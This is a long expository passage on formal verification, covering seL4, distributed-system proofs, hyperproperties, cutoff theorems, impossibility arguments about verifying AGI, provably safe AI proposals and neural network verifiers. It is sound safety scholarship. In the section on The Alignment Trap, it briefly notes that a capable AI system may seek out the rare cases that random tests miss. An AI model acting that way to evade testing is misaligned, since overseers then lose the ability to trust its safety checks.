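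Designing and specifying the seL4 kernel, and writing a prototype and about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly two and a half person-years. The proof took about 20, with some 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 on seL4 itself. The developers estimated that proving a similar kernel with the same methods would take 6 person-years.

The two steps of the proof exposed different kinds of mistake. The step from the abstract to the executable specification led to about 500 changes, about half of which concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design. The step down to C uncovered 160 bugs, mostly typos, misread specifications and incomplete updates. None was a deep mistake in an algorithm, because the C programmers had followed a very precise specification. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of the 160.

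The kernel was much harder to divide into components than into layers. About 80 per cent of the effort in the first step went into establishing invariants, and every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant. An invariant about the scheduler's queues, for example, requires a proof that no unrelated part of the kernel overwrites them. A system call added later, which combined several existing ones, took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify. Another later change gave programs a faster way to reply to each other. It affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but verifying it took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort, because it broke important invariants.

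The properties that users care about most came after the refinement proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, bring together results that first appeared in these years:

| Year | Result |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The C code behaves as the abstract specification requires |
| 2011 | Programs cannot change data, or gain access rights, without authorisation |
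| 2011 | Every system call finishes within a calculated time |
| 2013 | Suitably configured, the kernel keeps programs from learning each other's data |
| 2013 | The machine code behaves as the C code does |
| 2013 | A start-up program sets up the access rights that the system's designer specified |

By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The later proofs about access and secrecy took much less effort than the original one, because the developers could prove these properties at the more abstract layers and use refinement to carry the results down to the code. This is the best evidence that a team can build on one laborious proof to add further guarantees with less effort.

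The verification relies on fewer assumptions than it did in 2010, because on some processors the proof about machine code means the compiler and linker no longer have to be assumed correct. It still assumes that the cache management, assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct. The seL4 developers also describe a weaker spot in the treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that translates the addresses programs use into physical ones. They proved the conditions they believe are necessary for the kernel's own memory to behave normally, but the proof assistant doesn't ensure that these conditions are complete.

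Several of the other conditions concern whatever runs on top of the kernel. A device that writes directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so someone must verify the driver that controls it. Programs meant to be isolated must not have write access to each other. These conditions are the assumption half of a contract, and the people who build a system on seL4 have to meet them. The verified start-up program meets the condition on access rights. For the rest of the system, a project report by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, describes a detailed but informal plan for splitting one overall theorem into proofs about the parts.

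### Adding crashes and lost messages later

In a distributed system, the proof also has to cover crashes, an unreliable network and servers that act at the same time. IronFleet and Verdi, two of the three systems in which Fonseca and colleagues later found bugs, keep most of these difficulties out of most of the proof.

IronFleet has three layers, which Hawblitzel and colleagues illustrate with a lock that only one server may hold at a time. The specification is a list of the servers that have held the lock, and each step adds one name. The protocol layer has separate servers that hand over the lock by message. The proof that this layer refines the specification relies on the invariant that either one server holds the lock or one message handing it over is in transit. The implementation layer is the program each server runs, with numbers of limited size and messages made of bytes.

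The protocol layer treats each server's turn, in which it reads messages, updates its data and sends replies, as a single indivisible step. On real servers, these turns can overlap. Suppose server 1 reads, server 2 reads, server 1 sends, and server 2 sends. Server 2 read its message before server 1 sent anything, so the result would be the same if server 1 had finished its turn before server 2 began. Rearranging events this way makes each turn uninterrupted, so a proof about indivisible turns also covers overlapping ones. Hawblitzel and colleagues used a verifier to check that the code meets the condition that allows this rearrangement, and proved by hand that the condition is sufficient. Developing the method and building two systems with it took about 3.7 person-years.

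Verdi lets a developer begin by assuming an unrealistically reliable network. *Compositional and Automated Verification of Distributed Systems* (Wilcox, 2021) also uses a lock as its example. Clients ask a central server for the lock and send a message to release it. On a network that never duplicates messages, about 500 lines of proof show that two clients never hold the lock at once. If the network can duplicate messages, the program is wrong, because a client may release the lock and acquire it again before a second copy of its release message arrives. The server then treats the lock as free and gives it to another client.

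The developer doesn't have to change the program or its proof. Verdi contains a function T, called a verified system transformer, that takes any system S and returns a new system T(S). One such transformer gives every message a number and makes each receiver ignore numbers it has already seen from the same sender. Its correctness theorem has this form:

if S satisfies Φ on the friendly network, then T(S) satisfies Φ′ on the harsher one

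Φ′ is the version of Φ that applies to the transformed system. For message numbering, Φ′ and Φ are identical. The proof uses simulation, matching each step of T(S) on the harsher network to a step of S on the friendly one, or to no step if the receiver discards a duplicate.

Another transformer copies a program across several servers so that it survives crashes, using a protocol called Raft. It has 530 lines of code and 50,000 lines of proof. When it is used on a small single-machine database, the database itself needs only about 280 lines of proof. The next application can reuse the 50,000 lines, whereas seL4's invariants are mostly specific to seL4.

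Transformers add one layer to one application, so they don't help with a database that uses a separate lock service. Wilcox and his collaborators built another tool, Disel, for such systems. It keeps each service's messages separate, so a proof about the lock service can ignore the database's messages, except where the developer declares that one service's actions depend on the other's state.

### A step that was really three

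ZooKeeper is a widely used system for coordinating groups of servers, written in Java without proofs. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues wrote its official TLA+ models, which a model checker can search for errors. Their 2025 paper, *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, reports that these models leave out details in which bugs can hide.

One example occurs after the servers elect a new leader. Each of the other servers records the number of the new leader's term, stores the transactions it has missed, and sends a confirmation. The model treats these actions as one step, but the Java code carries them out one after another and leaves the storing to a separate thread. A server can therefore crash after recording the new term but before storing the transactions. It can also confirm transactions that aren't on its disk yet.

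Neither situation exists in the coarser model, so the code does not refine the model, and checking the model can't reveal what happens next. A server with a new term number and old data looks more up to date than it is, which is dangerous if the servers later elect it leader. IronFleet had to justify treating several actions as one, but nobody had done this for ZooKeeper.

A finer model of the whole system would be too large to check. Even on the existing model, the checker ran for more than ten days with three servers, three transactions, and at most three crashes and three network failures. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wrote coarse and fine models for the phases of the protocol (election, discovery, synchronisation and normal operation). To examine the synchronisation phase, they combine its fine model with coarse models of the others. A coarse model may omit a phase's internal steps,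 but it must keep every action that can affect the other phases.

With these combinations they found six severe bugs that violated five kinds of invariant, and ZooKeeper's developers have adopted the fixes. The same weakness is probably common, since Ouyang and colleagues looked at the TLA+ models of five other systems, including MongoDB, and the models often ignored what happens when several threads run on one server. As with Specula, finding bugs this way doesn't prove that ZooKeeper is correct, and the researchers compare the models with the code only by testing.

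### Secrets that refinement gives away

Even a flawless refinement proof doesn't preserve every requirement. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints one bit, and its specification allows it to print either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Someone who sees the output learns nothing, since both secrets are compatible with it. A program that always prints the secret refines this specification:

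| | Possible runs, as (secret, output) | Can an observer infer the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | No |
| Program that prints the secret | (0, 0), (1, 1) | Yes |

Both runs of the program are among the four that the specification allows. The secret was protected under the specification only because other runs were also possible, and refinement may remove those runs.

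seL4's abstract specification leaves a choice of this kind open. It lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready, so a kernel that chose the next thread according to one program's secret key would still refine it. Other programs could then learn about the key from the order in which they run. The real scheduler follows a fixed method, but this is a reason why the developers could not simply read secrecy off the 2009 theorem.

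John McLean, a computer security researcher, showed in the 1990s that such secrecy requirements fall outside the usual theory of safety and liveness, because no single run can violate them. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider, in *Hyperproperties* (2010), gave the wider class a name. An ordinary property P is a set of runs, and a system with the set of runs B satisfies it if B ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if

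B ∈ H

Let B(S) be the set of behaviors that a system S can produce. A system C refines a system A if B(C) ⊆ B(A). If A satisfies a property P, meaning that B(A) ⊆ P, then C also satisfies P, because B(C) ⊆ B(A) ⊆ P. Refinement doesn't always preserve a hyperproperty H, which is a set of sets of behaviors. A system satisfies H if its set of behaviors is a member of H, and H may contain B(A) without containing its subset B(C).

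The usual reply is a stricter definition of secrecy, which requires that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, even if their secrets differ. Refinement preserves this rule because it only removes runs, so every pair that remains was already in the larger set. However, the abstract specification can then no longer leave open any choice that an observer can see. The specification in the table fails the stricter rule because it can print 0 in one run and 1 in another. A verifier can check the rule by running two copies of the program side by side with different secrets and proving that their outputs never differ, which is an ordinary safety property of the pair.

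The strict limit on side effects, v = v⁰, also compares runs, and refinement preserves it too if it applies to every matching pair.

Secrecy can also fail when components run side by side. Suppose one component publishes m ⊕ k, where m is a secret bit and k is a random bit, and another component publishes k. Each output on its own is a random bit, but anyone who sees both can XOR them to recover m. The first component is secure only if nobody else publishes k, so its contract has to include this assumption.

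No form of refinement preserves secrecy against leaks that the models leave out. seL4's confidentiality theorem covers the places inside the kernel where data could be stored and later read, but not what a program can infer from how long something takes. The theorem also applies only to groups of programs that a special scheduler keeps apart, not to every pair of threads.

### Accidents without a faulty part

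Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and cannot be established one component at a time. One of her examples is the 1999 loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Most likely, the landing legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent, and their sensors briefly signalled contact with the ground. The software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still high above the surface. Brief false signals from the legs were normal, and the software was supposed to stop the engines on contact.

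Assume-guarantee reasoning would have caught this if the contracts had been complete. The software assumed that a contact signal meant contact, and the legs didn't guarantee it. Leveson's argument therefore concerns how people write contracts, and doesn't refute the rules for combining proofs. Contract writers tend to describe the connections they designed, such as wires and messages. The two heaters affect each other only through the air in the room, which the manufacturers may not have thought of as an interface.

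Her remedy is to start with the accidents the whole system must avoid, ask how each component could contribute to them even while it works correctly, and derive the component requirements from the answers. This fits well with formal methods, and Seshia and colleagues recommend something similar when they place the safety requirement on the car instead of its neural network. In the drying room, we would start from the 50-degree limit and require that all heaters together add at most 3 degrees after switching off. Two heaters could then add 1.5 degrees each, and the room would again stay at 49 or below.

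An engineer who knows everything in the room can divide up the 3 degrees in advance. This is harder when the parts come from different suppliers, or when someone adds a part years later. A manufacturer can prove that its heater adds at most 1.5 degrees, but it can't know how many heaters a customer will buy. Someone has to be responsible for the whole room and check the sum again whenever someone adds a heater.

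## When does a proof about a small case settle larger ones?

Nobody would have to check the drying room again after each purchase if one proof covered any number of heaters. The usual way to prove such a claim is induction. Let P(n) mean that a room with n heaters stays below 50 degrees. The proof needs a base case and a step:

P(1), and P(n) ⇒ P(n + 1) for every n ≥ 1

For the heaters in the drying room, the base case holds, but the induction step fails at the second heater, which can raise the room to 52 degrees. A rule for adding heaters can repair the step. Suppose each heater has a proven limit on its leftover heat, and the controller keeps a new heater off if it would bring the sum of the limits above 3 degrees. If the sum for the heaters in use is at most 3 degrees with n heaters installed, it is also at most 3 degrees with n + 1, because the controller never runs a new heater that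 would exceed it. The room then stays at 49 degrees or below, whichever heaters the customer buys.

### What carries over from one verified system to the next

A plan to verify simple problems first and harder ones later needs the same two ingredients if the early proofs are to settle the later cases. Suppose researchers verify a sorting routine, a compiler and an operating system kernel, and hope to end with an AI system. Call the systems S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and their specifications Φ₁, Φ₂, Φ₃. Someone would also have to prove, for every k,

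if Sₖ satisfies Φₖ, then Sₖ₊₁ satisfies Φₖ₊₁

No such theorem extends a proof about sorting to a kernel. A kernel's specification is about memory and access rights, and the correctness of insertion sort implies nothing about either. Refinement and contracts do let one proof build on another, but only between the layers or components of one system.

Tools, lemmas and experience are what usually carry over from one proof to the next. The seL4 developers built tools and libraries that should greatly reduce the effort of verifying a similar kernel, and Verdi's users can reuse its proof about the Raft protocol for each new application. This reuse is a good reason to start with simple problems, and it supports a forecast that the next proof will take a manageable amount of work. The forecast can still be wrong if the next problem is of a different kind, such as one whose specification nobody can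 write.

### Rings of any size

For some families of systems, checking a few small members settles all the others. The size at which checking can stop is called a cutoff. Suppose n computers share a printer and pass a token around a ring, and only the computer with the token may print. A model checker can search every state of a ring of four computers and confirm that no two ever print at once, but it can't repeat this for every n.

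Emerson and Namjoshi (1995), in *Reasoning about Rings*, proved that it doesn't have to. Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, sets out the conditions:

- All the computers run the same program, and each passes the token only to the next one in a fixed direction.
- There is one token, which any computer may hold at the start. It carries no information, and the computers have no other way to communicate.
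- A computer that receives the token eventually passes it on.
- The property does not depend on how many steps something takes.

The cutoff then depends only on which computers the property mentions together:

| The property is about | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each computer on its own | Every computer that wants to print eventually gets the token | 2 |
| Each computer and the next one | Two neighbours never use a shared tool at the same time | 3 |
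| Any two computers | No two computers print at the same time | 4 |
| Each computer, the next one and any other | After a computer starts its task, the next one starts before any other does | 5 |

If the cutoff is c, a ring of size n ≥ c has the property exactly when the ring of size c does. Rings smaller than c must be checked separately.

The proof uses the fact that a stretch of ring the property doesn't mention behaves like a single computer. It receives the token, keeps it for a while and passes it on. Take a ring of 1,000 computers and a property about computers 0 and 400. The stretch of 399 computers on one side and the stretch of 599 on the other can each shrink to one computer, which leaves a ring of four. A ring of four also covers properties about computer 0 and its neighbour on either side. Since the ring looks the same from every position, results for computer 0 hold for all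 the others.

The condition about steps is necessary because "the token returns within five moves" is true in a ring of five and false in a ring of six. The theorem places almost no restriction on the program. A computer may count how often the token comes back, but it can't detect how many other computers held it in between.

Researchers have also found cutoffs for other arrangements. In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues describe systems in which a process may act only if some other process is in a certain state. If each process has Q possible states, the cutoff is Q + 2, so a program with ten states only has to be checked in systems of up to 12 processes. Namjoshi used a related method to verify how any number of devices take turns on a standard data bus for cars.

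### When the token carries one bit

These results are exceptions, since Apt and Kozen had already proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986) that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for every size of a system. As Namjoshi explains, their proof mainly relies on the fact that a ring of n processes can imitate the first n steps of any computation. Deciding whether a property holds for all ring sizes would then mean deciding whether the computation ever halts, which Turing had shown no algorithm can do for every program.

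Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem cannot be extended even to a token that carries a single bit, because the problem then becomes undecidable. Namjoshi proves this by using the bit to count. He starts from a simple computer that has two counters and can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero, which is enough to run any program. Each process in the ring stores one bit per counter, and a counter's value is the number of processes whose bit for that counter is set. The process that starts with the token runs the program and sends instructions such as "add 1" around the ring, coded as a series of bits.

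The property to check is that this process never reaches the instruction "halt". If the program halts after a million steps, the property fails in every ring of a million or more processes, but it may hold in smaller rings. No algorithm can calculate a cutoff for all such rings, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Small changes to the arrangement can have the same effect. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) extended the cutoffs to stars and to networks in which every process can reach every other, but also proved that the problem becomes undecidable once processes may choose which direction to send the token. Anyone relying on a cutoff therefore has to check that the real system meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

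### Most faults are small

Where no cutoff theorem applies, engineers often check small cases anyway. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed the small-scope hypothesis, that most faults show up in some small instance. His tool Alloy searches every case up to a size the user chooses.

The four faulty sorting programs fit the hypothesis well. One returns the input unchanged, one returns an empty list, one returns only the first element, and one returns a sorted list without repeats. Only seven lists of at most two elements use just the numbers 1 and 2, and each program gets at least one of them wrong. The lists [2, 1], [1, 2] and [1, 1] are enough to expose all four.

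Unlike a cutoff theorem, the hypothesis is an empirical claim about most faults, not all. Much of the evidence comes from model checkers. They can search only small configurations of a distributed system, yet they found six severe bugs in ZooKeeper and many more in the systems that Specula examined. This evidence is biased, because a tool that searches only small cases can't find faults that appear only in larger ones.

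The 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are a fairer sample, since the researchers who found them also read the code and tried large inputs. At least three of them appeared only with long messages or lists, and the image decoder bug that Claude found appeared only with a very large input. These cases suggest that checking small instances exposes most mistakes in a program's logic but often misses mistakes about memory and the size of numbers.

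A property can hold for hundreds of sizes and then fail. Suppose a server tracks the number of connected clients in an 8-bit counter, which can hold values from 0 to 255, and deletes its shared data when the counter is 0. When the 256th client connects, the counter wraps around to 0, and the server deletes data that 256 clients are using. The requirement that the server never delete data in use holds for up to 255 clients and fails at 256.

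Checks with 1 to 100 clients would all pass without revealing this fault. An attempt at induction would reveal it, because the step from n to n + 1 clients requires the counter to show n + 1 afterwards, and for n = 255 it shows 0. If engineers already suspect the counter, they can find the fault more easily by replacing the 8-bit counter in their model with a 2-bit one. The 2-bit counter overflows at the fourth client, which a small search will reach.

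### Rice's theorem

The undecidability results so far concern one program copied many times. Henry Rice proved a more general theorem in 1953. For any set that contains some but not all computable functions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes is in the set. The theorem is about the functions programs compute, so it doesn't cover questions about their text, such as whether a program is shorter than 100 lines.

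A version for safety is easy to prove. Given any program M and input w, we can build a new program that first runs M on w in isolation and then performs a forbidden action. The new program is safe exactly if M never finishes on w. A verifier that correctly classified every program as safe or unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a verifier that always answers and is always right. It allows a sound verifier that sometimes rejects a safe program or gives up. It also doesn't make any particular program impossible to verify. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts its input, but we can prove in a page that insertion sort does.

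### From all programs to one AI system

Several authors have argued that results of this kind put verified safety out of reach for general AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an alignment property as a set P of the kind Rice considered, and an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own program without restriction. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it has property P. Gumbau Mezquita also considers a proposal by other researchers to restrict AI to machines that always halt and have finitely many states. He concedes that exhaustive search can check any single machine of this kind, though the search may be hopelessly long. But a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across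 all finite configurations.

His main new result is about programs that modify themselves. Let N(x) be the program that x turns itself into. He proves that, for many rules N, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the change from x to N(x) preserves P. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property of x, "N preserves P at x". He concludes that a safety certificate can stay valid only if the system has stopped changing what it computes.

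That conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem is about all programs x, while a developer deals with one program and its successors. Suppose a heating controller rewrites its daily schedule from experience, but a fixed last line in its code switches the heater off at a reading of 45, regardless of the schedule. The controller computes a new function every day, and one proof that the heater switches off at 45 covers all of them. Gumbau Mezquita comes close to accepting this. He writes that the theorem need not apply if the system may make only a small, fixed set of changes, though it would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

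Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, so a system can behave well on those and badly elsewhere. This is true of testing, but a verifier that reads the program isn't limited in this way. Hoare's proof about division, for example, covers infinitely many inputs in three short checks. For the same reason, a supervisor can be less capable than the system it supervises, contrary to what Gumbau Mezquita assumes, just as Lean's small kernel can check proofs that it couldn't have found.

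Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar-sounding conclusion from different definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

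Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system A judges whether programs always stop. They construct a program G that runs A on G itself. G runs forever if A answers that G always stops, and stops at once otherwise. If A is safe, it can't answer that G always stops, because the answer would be false. So G stops, and a person who assumes that A is safe can prove this and thereby solve a problem that A never will.

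The proof depends on a question about A's own answer. Another AI system could answer it correctly, and someone could try to trap a person in a similar way by asking whether they will answer "no". The definition of AGI is so strict that a system fails it by declining this one question, even if it solves every other problem that humans can. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice, may avoid the conflict. The theorem uses "safe" to mean "truthful", so it doesn't show that a system must be harmful or that nobody can verify it. A system that declines to answer about G can be both safe and trusted.

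*The Alignment Trap* claims that verification is coNP-complete, and its argument relies more on how much computation verification takes than on Rice's theorem. The proof starts with a logical formula that has m yes-or-no variables, and defines a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. Proving the policy safe then means proving that the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, which is a famously hard problem. If the formula is false for only one input, the policy fails on 1/2ᵐ of the inputs. The construction therefore only shows that verification is hard for error tolerances below 1/2ᵐ.

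This limit undermines the preprint's claim that practical tolerances, such as one in a billion, are out of reach for complex systems. One in a billion is below 1/2ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of length 29. As m grows, the proof covers only tolerances closer to zero. For larger tolerances, random tests can help. If the tests resemble real use, about 3 million without a failure support an error rate below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. A fair objection in the preprint is that a capable system may seek out the rare cases that random tests miss.

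The preprint also claims that robustly safe settings of a neural network's parameters take up zero volume among all possible settings. Its proof assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the parameters. But under that assumption, if a network has a margin of 0.2 and needs only 0.1, every sufficiently close setting of its parameters is safe too, and together these settings fill a region with positive volume. In the preprint's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold.

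### Choosing a program that can be verified

The most direct reply to the arguments from Rice's theorem is that nobody needs a verifier for every program. Engineers can write a program and its proof together, and discard any design they can't verify. The seL4 developers, for example, wrote one kernel with its proof in mind.

*Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) describes a method that takes a specification and automatically constructs a component that works however many copies of it run together. The method only has to find a component that works for a small, fixed number of copies, because a cutoff theorem guarantees that it will also work for larger numbers.

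The reply also works for programs that change themselves. Suppose the first version of a system has a proof that it meets Φ. The system may install a new version only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version meets Φ and leaves the checker in place. By induction, every version meets Φ, just as every new heater in the drying room stayed within the total. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker may reject many safe versions.

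Replacing the checker is harder. Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently strong, consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency, so the old checker cannot fully justify a new one that uses the same logic. People would have to trust the new checker for other reasons, as they trust Lean's kernel now.

These theorems apply only to restricted systems. The token in the ring must carry no information, so the theorem no longer applies if an office wants the token to carry the length of the print queue. Gumbau Mezquita lists the limitations of several methods for AI systems. A system that must prove each action safe before taking it can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long, and one that may plan only a few steps ahead can't take long-term consequences into account. *The Alignment Trap* similarly describes limiting what AI systems can express as one of three ways forward. Neither work shows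 how much useful ability would be lost, and the theorems can't determine it, because it depends on how many of the programs people want have proofs that someone can find.

### Trained networks

It is less clear how far this reply covers neural networks, because their parameters come from training and not from a programmer with a proof in mind. Rice's theorem itself rarely prevents verification here, since a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes and, on a real computer, has finitely many possible inputs. An exhaustive check would work in principle, but the practical obstacle is how much computation it takes. An AI agent that writes and runs programs and stores its results is closer to the setting of Rice's theorem, since with enough memory it could carry out any computation.

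Engineers can still design the parts around the network. Suppose a network g looks at the weather forecast x and proposes the sensor reading at which the heater should switch off. The controller actually uses

u = min(45, g(x))

Whatever g outputs, u never exceeds 45, and the proof takes one line. The same approach works for an agent that can make payments only through a program that checks each one against a logged approval. The approach works only for requirements that the surrounding program can check, so it doesn't help with a chatbot whose answers may harm some readers and not others.

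Cutoff theorems don't carry over to the network itself. A ring of 400 computers contains 400 copies of the program that engineers checked in a ring of four, but a network with a million parameters generally isn't made up of copies of one with 1,000, and separate training runs can produce quite different parameters. An inductive step would need a fixed relation between the two networks, which training doesn't guarantee. The proof that u is at most 45 still holds for a network of any size because it makes no assumption about g.

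## How far has verification of AI systems moved beyond toy problems?

Capping a network's output avoids the question of what the network computes, but researchers have also proved facts about trained networks themselves. The best-known proofs, from 2017, concern networks with about 13,000 parameters each, and verification competitions have since included a network with about 138 million. In network size, the field has moved far beyond toy problems (problems small or simple enough that people can finish and inspect the specification and the proof), but size is only one of the things that make a network hard to verify.

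### Three directions of difficulty

Suppose engineers have proved that a small network, which reads a weather forecast and proposes when a heater should switch off, never proposes a reading above 45. The problem could become harder in three directions:

- The network could be larger, with a million parameters instead of a hundred.
- The environment could be wider. The proof would then have to cover the temperature of the room over a whole winter, with sensor errors and open doors, instead of a single output.
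- The property could be richer, such as "nobody in the room comes to harm" instead of "the output is at most 45".

Success in one direction is little evidence of success in the others. For example, the property "nobody comes to harm" is hard to verify even for a heater that has no neural network.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's challenge problems

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI systems act only through hardware and software that provably follow rules set by people. A chip would run a program only after checking a proof that the program obeys the chip's rules, and it would erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with the chip. The AI system that wrote the program would not have to be trustworthy.

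Trained networks don't fit this plan easily, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using a network to discover an algorithm and then discarding the network. Researchers would work out how the network calculates its answers (mechanistic interpretability), rewrite the algorithm as ordinary code, and prove the code correct. The paper ends with challenge problems that people can work on separately, including automating this extraction, building software that provably lacks certain security flaws, and building hardware that detects tampering.

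Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues tried the extraction in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small networks on 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their program converted each network into a finite-state machine and searched for short formulas describing its steps. It produced working Python code for 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write the code directly. This worked because each task can be done by a short program, which may not be true of recognising pedestrians.

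The eventual goal is much broader than these tasks. Omohundro has discussed the risk that criminals could take over groups of self-driving vehicles and block roads to extort money. He wants formal models of every relevant level of the system, and wants manufacturers to provide machine-checkable certificates that the whole system meets its safety criteria. In a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he accepts that the transition to provably safe replacements will probably be very difficult. He expects AI to make formal methods much more practical, and wants engineers to design systems to be verifiable from the start.

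### Forty-five small networks for avoiding collisions

The standard test case for network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers, for the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

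In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used the verifier of the same name to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires that a network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they checked it on. It found inputs that violated some of the other properties, and some checks ran out of time.

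The difficulty comes from the neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it either passes the sum on or outputs 0. If we knew which each neuron does, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex puts off splitting the problem into these cases for as long as it can, and in practice it needs only a tiny fraction of them.

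Katz and colleagues also proved that finding an input that violates such a property is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 for "false" or 1 for "true", and the puzzle requires at least one of them to be true. A neuron can help compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

which is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if all three are false. For "not a", one uses 1 − a. A network that adds up the results for m such requirements outputs m exactly when all of them hold. To exclude values between 0 and 1, one can add the output a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is 0 only if a is 0 or 1. A fast method for checking every network would therefore also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

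As with chip design, the cases people want to verify may be much easier than the worst case.

### Bounding and branching

Most current network verifiers combine two steps, and a network with two neurons is enough to show both. For an input x between −1 and 1, let

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The property to prove is y ≤ 1. It is true, because y is just x without its sign.

The first step is to bound the network's output, most simply by tracking the range of possible values through the network. Each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, even though no x makes that happen.

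The second step, branching, splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Together, these cases prove the property. In a large network, the verifier bounds each case again, splits those still undecided, and stops if it finds a real input that breaks the property.

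Each split can double the work, so 20 in a row can produce about a million cases. A better bound may avoid them. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

This proves the property without any split. The two x terms cancel because the method tracks that both neurons depend on the same input, which the simple ranges leave out. Much of the work in modern verifiers is choosing good lines, and these tools process many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

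### From thousands of parameters to millions

Since 2020 researchers have compared such tools at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). One of its benchmarks turns the ACAS Xu properties into 186 questions. By 2022 the best tool for this benchmark could answer all of them within about two minutes each. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses sloped lines like the one above, won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Its developers say it is suitable for image networks with millions of parameters.

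The largest network in the competition has been VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. That ratio exaggerates the progress because the ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of possible encounters, while image classifiers are usually checked only for local robustness, meaning that the label stays the same when one image changes slightly. If the allowed change is small enough, most neurons can't switch between passing a value on and outputting 0, so few of them need a split. A large network with a tiny permitted change can therefore be easier to verify than a small network with a wide range of inputs. The type of network also matters, and the vision transformers in the competition have had fewer than 100,000 parameters.

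Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it so that its bounds stay tight, although this usually reduces its accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided looking inside the network altogether in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the winning label can't change. If σ is the strength of the noise and the winning label has probability p, the result can't change as long as the image moves by less than

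r = σ × z(p)

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the average below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7 per cent, z(p) is 2 and r is 0.5.

For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported that 49 per cent of test images received a correct label that was guaranteed up to a distance of 0.5. That distance is small, equal to changing one colour in one pixel by half its range. The guarantee is also statistical, because the method estimates p from samples, and it applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on the original image. Still, the method works for networks that were too large for the exact methods of the time, because the proof does not depend on their internal structure.

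Network verifiers have a trusted base, like any other proof tool. Many treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used this difference to find images whose labels changed even though a verifier had certified that they couldn't. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Zhou and colleagues trained networks with violations that are hard to find by ordinary search. Any verifier that certifies such a network must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in leading tools.

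### Good advice and a collision

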